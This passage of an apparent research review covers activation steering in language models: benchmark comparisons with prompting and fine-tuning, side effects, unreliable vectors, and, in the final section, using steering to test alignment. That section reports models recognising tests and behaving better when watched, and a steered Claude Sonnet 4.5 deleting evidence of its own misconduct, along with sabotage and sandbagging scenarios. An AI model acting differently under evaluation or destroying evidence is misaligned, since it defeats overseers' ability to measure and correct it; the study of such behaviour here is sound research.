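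The formula matters because relevance fell steadily as steering got stronger with every method Wu and colleagues tested. They therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one using half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

The judge makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen list answers that scored zero even though the concept, or something close to it, was visible. For example, a model steered towards "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy". In a small trial with Danish students, they found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

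### Why the baseline is hard to beat

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model turn each concept into a short instruction, which they placed before the user's request. For fine-tuning, they trained on example responses that contain the concept. The table gives average scores at layer 20 of two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, learns a change to the activations within a small subspace instead of changing the weights.

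| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Average difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Prompting scored highest on both models. The trained vector slightly outscored LoRA on the larger model, but no other vector scored close to the fine-tuned models.

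The linear probe scored low on steering even though it was among the best methods at detecting concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranked them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. A classifier can rely on anything that correlates with a concept, and adding that correlate to the activations may not produce the concept. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection improved a great deal but steering got slightly worse.

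They also admit that the test may have been unfair to the autoencoders. The automatic labels that supplied the concepts often describe single words and miss more abstract properties, so a feature may fail because its label is poor. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix this by using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

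With these features, steering scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. Prompting also did better than in the original benchmark, possibly because "baseball" is an easier concept than many automatic labels. Easier concepts don't explain all of steering's improvement, however, because on the concept rating alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting, which it had not done with the original labels.

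The match with LoRA rests on an indirect comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used other concepts, and did not train LoRA on their own concepts. They also kept only topics for which a good feature existed, whereas a developer who needs a particular concept may find that the autoencoder has no good feature for it. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach. Still, their result shows that a well-chosen feature can do more than AxBench's results suggested. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

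In the AxBench table, moving from the smaller to the larger model raised prompting's score by 0.34, more than any other method's, which is another reason for caution about steering. Researchers at Google DeepMind saw the same effect when their model was upgraded during a project. They had used the BiPO method to train steering vectors for Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model family, on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. LoRA gained 17.8 points from the same questions, but putting all 256 into the prompt as worked examples gained only 4. Even a vector trained for a single step on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

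On the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vector still raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95 per cent, and LoRA reached at least that. Adding the vector to the LoRA-trained model no longer helped. Steering also made free-form answers slightly worse, and an internal customer who had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred the prompted one. The vector had lost little of its effect on the multiple-choice questions, but the new models were better at following instructions and learning from examples.

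Some of the early success was due to a labelling error. The vector seemed to improve the model's ability to recognise made-up answers on one part of another benchmark, HaluEval, from 25 to 56 per cent, until the team discovered that they had reversed the labels for the correct answers. They also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because a vector could score well by making the model sensitive to simple patterns in the answer options. This doubt applies equally to the 95 and 92.6 per cent figures.

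Alex Turner, who had led the first activation-addition experiments, and Mark Kurzeja called the outcome "largely negative". Turner added that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been sceptical and had predicted the outcome better than Turner himself had. Turner still expected steering to have targeted uses.

### Broad traits and exact wording

How steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a study from March 2026, compared the two at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model should express a general trait, such as autonomy. At the second, it should do so in a certain manner, for instance by describing decisions as its own. At the third, it should use particular words, such as "self-authored". A judge rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, so the harmonic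 means are not on the AxBench scale. These are the scores for personality traits on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | General trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Average difference | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

A vector computed as a simple average difference worked as well as a prompt for a general trait but had no effect on exact wording. The trained vector kept some of its effect on exact wording, but its score fell to 0.71 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.86 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 3.30 and 3.36 for the prompt. The drop was similar for sentiment and for features of language such as redundancy. Steering's good results for general traits also depend on which prompt it is compared with. When Xu and colleagues put three worked examples into the prompt, the prompt beat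 every vector on general personality traits in both Qwen and Llama.

Xu and colleagues connect the drop to levels of processing in the mind. A simpler explanation may be that the two answers in each of their training pairs differ in as few words as possible. If the only difference is one phrase, averaging over the rest of the answer leaves little to build a vector from. A constant vector also acts at every token, while "self-authored" only has to appear once, where it makes sense.

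In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, prompting made Gemma-2-9B follow 85.7 per cent of format instructions, compared with 71.9 per cent for the best version of their gated method, PSR. Five of the twelve instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "several sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, PSR with a vector in every layer beat prompting on three of four models.

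### Imitating a prompt

Training adjusts PSR's vectors and gates to reproduce the activation changes that an instruction in the prompt causes. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version, A-PSR, adds up the errors from every layer, so training discourages early changes that make later activations harder to match.

Steering can imitate a prompt very closely. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, from layer 10 onwards, steering Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy reproduced the activations under the original instruction more closely than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. A-PSR may also do better than the prompt does on average, because its training examples leave out failed prompts where possible.

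On AxBench, the steering method A-PSR beat prompting, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the improvement to a stronger presence of the concept. On the smaller model, however, the answers became noticeably less relevant. The methods also had unequal resources, since A-PSR trains on 72 responses per concept written by a more capable language model, while the prompt is a short instruction.

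The results for persona traits are similar. At the same level of coherence, two Llama models expressed the traits about as strongly with A-PSR as with prompting, and Qwen2.5-7B expressed them more strongly with A-PSR (83.9 points against 71.6). By early 2026, a steering method had beaten prompting on AxBench, where earlier steering methods had failed. However, the only side effects AxBench measures are losses of relevance and fluency.

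### Counting the side effects

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues published SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They applied it to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen intervene on activations, and the other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two forms of prompting. The concepts again come from autoencoder labels, and most methods train on 72 contrast pairs for each of 500 concepts.

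One metric measures how clearly the concept appears in the answers. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, school mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, social bias (two metrics), compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three measure how well the method transfers to other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

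To compare side effects measured on different scales, Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of its metric and take the average:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on metric $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for all other metrics. They reverse the sign for metrics where lower is better, such as compliance with harmful requests. If fluency drops from 1.9 to 1.7, it contributes 0.1 to the sum. A composite of 0.10 means the model has lost, on average, a tenth of each metric's range.

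They then vary the strength of each method and plot the composite side effect against the concept score. No activation method reaches a higher concept score than prompting on either model without a larger composite side effect. At the strength that maximises its AxBench-style score, A-PSR raises the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR still beats prompting on the AxBench formula, so Yang and colleagues don't contradict Heyman and Vandeputte. But that lead is no longer a reason to prefer A-PSR once the effects on the model's other abilities are counted.

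A-PSR makes the concept appear more strongly than the prompt does, but it has side effects. Whether they are acceptable depends on the application. The composite score gives equal weight to social bias and school mathematics, which few developers would do, and an average can hide one large loss among several small ones. On some individual metrics, certain steering methods do better than prompting.

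At the same concept score, trained vectors generally had smaller side effects than vectors calculated from averages. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training gives the method feedback on the text it produces, while taking an average difference does not directly constrain the resulting behaviour. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it was not meant to affect. When they reversed such a vector, the improvement vanished or turned into a loss. If slightly disturbing the model were helpful in general, the improvement would have survived the reversal, so these vectors probably contain more than the intended concept.

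Testing in other languages separates a method's effect on the concept from the damage it does. Yang and colleagues took methods trained and tuned on English and applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results on Gemma-2-2B, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. Each cell gives the English result, then the average for the other four languages. Retention is the share of the English gain in overall score that remains in the other languages.

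| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Average difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 |

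The concept still mostly appears in languages other than English. The average-difference vector produces as much of it as in English, but relevance and fluency fall more than twice as much. Of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues list, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 lose more relevance outside English and 9 lose more fluency. Checking only whether the concept appears would therefore make these vectors seem to transfer better than they do.

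In A-PSR's row, English relevance falls by 0.48 points, about a quarter of that scale, while fluency hardly falls. The composite hides this difference. Some loss of relevance is inevitable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into its answer, but prompting reduces relevance by less than a quarter as much as A-PSR does.

The stronger methods, A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1, also need considerably more data than the average-difference vector, which is weak but gets much of its full effect from a handful of examples.

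Yang and colleagues ran the more resource-intensive tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts. They also chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to report its English results. They acknowledge that reusing the prompts may inflate the scores of methods with an adjustable strength. This would favour steering over prompting, so it does not weaken their main conclusion.

### Where steering keeps an advantage

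Developers can adjust a steering vector's strength in small steps, and raising it can make a concept more prominent than a prompt can. Instructing a model to mention the bridge "a little more" doesn't give them this control. Yang and colleagues consider the ability to produce such strong effects the main reason to keep using activation steering.

Vectors also work better than prompts when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions. In work on RePS, Wu and colleagues compared vectors with system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, for suppressing a concept. A later message could override the system prompt, and this was easier in models that were better at following instructions. The vector kept working because the model adds it whatever the message contains. It also suppressed concepts better than the system prompt when the message was long and full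 of examples of the unwanted behaviour. This evidence comes from the method's developers and concerns suppression, which most of the comparisons above did not test.

Developers can combine steering with prompting. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on format instructions, using a single-layer PSR vector along with the prompt raised the share of instructions that the model followed from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. On Mistral-7B, the share rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but the text's coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

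Some of the side effects may come from steering for longer than necessary. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, note that a prompt affects later tokens only through their attention to the context. They therefore steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and left the rest of the generation unsteered. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering.

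They also worked out how strong such a brief intervention must be. Suppose a vector of strength $\lambda$ acts on a set of positions $S$, and an attention head gives position $i$ the weight $a_i$. If steering doesn't change the weights, the same vector at one position $j$ has the same effect on the head's output at strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If the head attends equally to 128 positions steered at strength 0.1, steering a single position needs a strength of 12.8 to have the same effect on that head's output. The formula covers only one head and does not give the best strength for behaviour, so Zhu and Zhu chose that strength by experiment.

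Zhu and Zhu tested brief steering on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It often kept most of the control that steering every token gave, and did less harm to accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, while steering was stronger for refusing harmful requests and giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models box their answers by default, which a request for plain text has to override. If they are right, steering is most useful for getting a model to do something it tends not to do.

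The models in these studies are small, old or both. SteerScope appeared in October 2026, but its two models date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 are newer but far less capable than the best systems. Gemini 1.5, the largest system in the comparison, is also from 2024. The change between its two versions suggests that prompting's advantage may grow as models follow instructions better. The RePS results suggest that such models may also be easier to persuade to ignore their instructions, which would make a steering vector more useful as a safeguard. None of these experiments tested either prediction on a leading model of 2026.

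## Why does steering fail on some inputs and behaviours?

The comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning use averages over many inputs, and an average can rise even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some of them. To find out how often this happens, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each test question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

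### When an average hides opposite effects

Tan and colleagues used the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues. For each input, they measured the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour, the target answer, by subtracting the other answer's logit from the target's. They did this at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the input's steerability. If the logit differences are −3, −1 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4. If they are 3, 2 and 1 instead, the steerability is −1, and stronger steering makes the target answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call inputs with negative steerability anti-steerable.

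Now take ten inputs with these steerabilities:

$$2.0,\ 1.8,\ 1.5,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.7,\ -0.4,\ -0.6,\ -1.0$$

The mean rise in the logit difference is 0.7, which doubles the odds of the target answer, so on average the vector seems to work. But the logit difference falls on three of the ten inputs, and a higher strength would lower it further. Such a fall may not change the model's answer. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 4, the model still almost always picks the target answer.

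### How often steering goes backwards

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. A language model wrote the questions in most of the datasets. The topics include political and religious views, personality traits, and behaviours that matter for safety, such as seeking power. For each dataset, they built a vector from 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on another 50 per cent.

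Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour. Most inputs clustered around one high value in datasets where steering worked well, such as the one on willingness to accept a neutral change of goals. Where it worked badly, the inputs often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Myopic reward showed this two-cluster pattern, although Panickssery and colleagues had reported a clear average gain for that behaviour in a larger Llama 2 model. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and almost always arrived at the layer they had already used, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

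Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler count on 36 such datasets. They added each vector at strength 1 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted the inputs whose logit difference fell. The difference fell for about a third of all inputs, and for 3 to 50 per cent of those in individual datasets.

They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding an instruction or five worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Braun (2025) adds in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a dataset that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with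 the others too. The agreement was much weaker for individual inputs, and for some pairs of prompt types it was negative. Whether an input moves backwards therefore depends on both the vector and the input.

### The influence of answer letters

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues made the target answer "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No" in yes-or-no questions, but steerability still depended on which one was the target. The model was easier to steer towards accepting a neutral change of goals when that answer was "B", while on a self-awareness dataset it was easier to steer when the target answer was "A". "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No", though not in every dataset. These two factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and very little in others.

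This differs from the tendency of language models to prefer one letter. A constant preference for "A" moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so correcting for the preference doesn't help.

Balanced training data failed to remove the bias, possibly because balancing cancels the difference between the letters only if that difference is equally large in both halves of the data. If it contributes +1 when the target is "A" and −0.6 when the target is "B", the average keeps a component of +0.2 towards "A". That component helps on questions where "A" is the target and hurts on the rest. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They expect models to have other such biases that are harder to spot than a bias towards a letter.

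### Changing the prompt or the model

A developer usually computes a vector with one prompt and uses it with many others. Tan and colleagues simulated this by changing the system prompt or the user's message. For example, in a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" or the opposite statement.

The datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and the changed prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept the same order. On average, though, steering worked less well with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues see this as a problem,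 because people often steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't normally show. Zhu and Zhu suspected that steering is most useful in those cases.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were also mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for the original prompts and 0.59 for the changed ones. Further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B also gave high correlations. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

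*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models, but it tested other methods, namely in-context task vectors and function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The study covered 11 tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words, and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five worked examples in its prompt.

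| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| In-context task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures favour the methods, because Da Silva and colleagues counted the best layer for each combination. Even so, the tuned function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases. In-context task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that the team tested them on. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, did not explain why only some models responded.

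DoLa, a method that compares the predictions of earlier and later layers to favour factual answers, showed a similar pattern. On TruthfulQA, it helped the original Llama model and Pythia but did little for the other eight models and made some of them slightly worse.

The results of Tan and of Da Silva are compatible, because steering can work much better in one model than in another even when the same behaviours are easy or hard to steer in both. A high rank correlation between models doesn't show how large the effect is in either, so a developer can't assume that a method for building steering vectors in one model will work in another.

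### When the differences cancel out

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations used to make the steering vector. The vector $s$ is the mean of the activation differences from all the contrast pairs. It resembles each difference if they all point in roughly the same direction; otherwise, the differences partly cancel when averaged.

Two differences of $(4,3)$ and $(4,-3)$ have a mean of $(4,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both. Now take four differences that are just as long:

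$$(3,4),\quad (3,-4),\quad (3,-4),\quad (-3,4)$$

The mean of the four differences is $(1.5,0)$. It is less than a third as long as each difference, and its cosine similarity is only 0.6 with the first three and −0.6 with the fourth. If each input needs a shift like its own difference, adding the mean moves the first three inputs partly in the right direction and the fourth in the wrong direction.

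Braun measured this cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. The ratio is 1.25 for the first example and 3.3 for the second. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was around 2 for the datasets easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the ratio would equal 1 divided by their average cosine similarity with the steering vector. The measured ratios would then correspond to average similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even the best vectors match the individual differences only roughly.

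Datasets with more agreement between the differences had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved backwards. The separation between the positive and negative activations was a second predictor. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the steering direction and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the group means and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ the standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher values went with more reliable steering.

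Braun concludes that hard-to-steer behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no constant vector can represent them well. But he also found that adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences between paired prompts much more similar in direction. In some formats, ten pairs gave almost the same direction as the full set. The resulting vectors steered no more reliably, so similar directions aren't enough for reliable steering. This is probably because every pair in a dataset contained the same two instructions, so the differences share whatever the instructions contribute, whether or not it controls the behaviour.

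### How well the predictors hold up

Braun's thesis and the paper with his colleagues use the same model and largely the same experiments, so the thesis isn't an independent confirmation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* offers a broader test, with 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Its main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

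$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

in which the denominator adds up the variance within the positive and the negative activations over all dimensions.

Across datasets and layers, the correlation between this signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. For the average cosine similarity that Braun and colleagues had used, it was between 0.63 and 0.82. Both measures still predicted steerability after controlling for dataset or layer. With all models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation.

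Some of this correlation may be due to the vector's length rather than its direction. The squared length is the numerator of the ratio, and a longer vector moves the activations further at the same strength setting. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that vectors built from pairs with larger gaps between their activations had stronger average effects, but much of the advantage disappeared when the vectors had equal length. Length alone does not explain well why some inputs move backwards, because shortening a vector normally weakens its effect without reversing it. Braun and colleagues found a link between agreement and the share of such inputs, which is therefore better evidence that direction matters.

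*Signatures of Steerability* also includes an artificial test in which the true direction of a feature is known. The researchers mixed this feature with many others, computed a steering vector from the resulting activations and compared it with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched. This suggests that vectors often fail because they miss the intended direction. But the test was built with one correct direction, so it can't rule out Braun's explanation that some behaviours have no such direction. The first problem calls for better contrast pairs, and the second for a more flexible intervention.

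A developer can compute both predictors before steering and discard a vector that is likely to be poor. The predictors don't identify the individual inputs on which an otherwise good vector will have the opposite effect, and the evidence for them comes from multiple-choice questions rather than free writing.

### Making the vector depend on the input

If different inputs need different shifts, an obvious remedy is to calculate the shift from the input. Heyman and Vandeputte's gate already does this for the strength, but it can only switch a vector on or off and scale it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method without that restriction. It computes

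$$h' = h + (g\cdot h + b)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the steering vector and training sets $g$ and $b$. With $g = (1,0)$ and $b = -1$, an activation of $(3,1)$ gives a strength of 2, and one of $(0,2)$ gives −1. The second activation therefore moves in the opposite direction, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte's gate would have left it unchanged. In principle this could correct inputs that a constant vector steers backwards. All shifts still lie along one line, however, so the method can't help when inputs need shifts in unrelated directions.

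Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, let the direction vary too. Their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), trains a network to compute a velocity $v_\theta(h,t,c)$ from the current activation $h$, the progress $t$ along the path and the desired concept $c$. In a flow of this kind, the activation changes according to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v_\theta(h,t,c).$$

In practice, the computer follows the path in small steps and recalculates the velocity after each one. A constant steering vector is the special case where the velocity is the same at every point. Because the concept is an input to the network, one trained network can also steer towards concepts not in its training data.

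Jin and colleagues report that, on such new concepts, FLAS scores 1.015 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B, without being tuned for each concept. It beats prompting in the original benchmark by a large margin on the smaller model and a slight one on the larger. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently, but A-PSR had already done so on both models, with separate training for every concept.

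FLAS learned paths that were curved and differed from token to token. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier assumptions about activation space may be incomplete. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a flexible network may learn a curved path even where a straight one would have worked. AxBench reports average scores, so FLAS's improvement on it doesn't show whether FLAS steers fewer inputs in the wrong direction.

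### When steering changes other behaviours

A vector that moves every input in the intended direction can still unintentionally change other behaviours. SteerScope found such side effects mostly by testing general abilities. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) focuses on behaviours that matter for safety. It used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on refusal, bias or hallucination, then tested the models on the other behaviours in a collection of 18 datasets.

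They call the unintended changes entanglement and measure them as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(y_j^{\text{steered}} - y_j\right)^2},$$

where $y_j$ is the score on the $j$-th of $N$ datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling. If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, their average change is zero, but the entanglement is 0.1. The measure treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less safe.

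All five methods had substantial side effects on behaviours they were not meant to change. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, and steering that weakened refusal often worsened the model's moral judgements. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, and the direction of the change differed between models. Siu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of these patterns. Because a side effect can reverse between models, developers have to test a vector's effects on other behaviours in each model they steer.

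## Can steering be used to test a model's alignment?

Since 2025, Anthropic and others have used steering vectors to test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend even when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Side effects are a particular problem when researchers steer a model to measure it, because they can mistake an unnoticed side effect for a fact about the model.

Many alignment tests put the model in an invented situation. For instance, it might run a company's email system and find a chance to delete files that incriminate it. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low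 rates of deception. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls evaluation awareness a key issue for alignment tests. After reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, recommended investigating it more deeply.

Some models write that they seem to be in a test, and evaluators can count how often they do. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models it examined, but those models may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

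To check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, evaluators can build a vector for "this is a test", subtract it from the model's activations during the test, and compare the model's behaviour with and without steering. If the model misbehaves more when steered, its normal score probably overstated its alignment. If nothing changes, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on recognising the test. Both conclusions can be wrong, because steering may have changed something besides the model's awareness of being tested, or may have left much of that awareness in place.

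Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open-weight models and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering towards awareness made models more willing to carry out harmful tasks presented as hypothetical.

### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

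For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrast pairs. One pair, Testing vs. Conversation, sets a sentence saying that the assistant is undergoing testing against one saying that it is having a conversation with a user. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time, at every token. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives these results for three sets of scenarios:

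| Scenarios | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with the most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented opportunities for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set, which had 100 prompts, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of them produced misaligned actions in 1 to 5 per cent of cases or in none, so the 8–9 per cent figure is the highest of many attempts. Without steering, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of these scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4, even with its evaluation awareness suppressed.

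As a control, Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of a test by less and caused no misaligned actions. This counts against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. However, Anthropic standardised the lengths of the autoencoder features but not those of the contrast-pair vectors, so the random features are not an exact match for those vectors.

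One example shows how hard the results are to interpret. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct. With the Testing vs. Conversation vector suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without writing anything about whether it should. The unsteered model may have recognised that it was being tested, although its answer didn't mention a test. But Anthropic also considers it possible that steering made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics, or damaged its reasoning.

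Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. The researchers used the activity of four features to predict which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, which still misbehaved occasionally, were misaligned. The predictions were slightly better than chance, so the features account for only a small part of the natural variation. That earlier version also reacted more strongly to suppression. Anthropic concludes that some, but not all, of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness. It adds that this need not involve deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

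A vector can also distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts without controlling the model's behaviour. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that, given one prompt of each kind, ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time. The direction did not detect sabotage, which here meant deliberate underperformance.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used four contrast-pair vectors and applied each at all layers. It set the strength at 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Higher strengths began to produce garbled or unusual text. The controls were now contrast pairs with a similar sentence structure but no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

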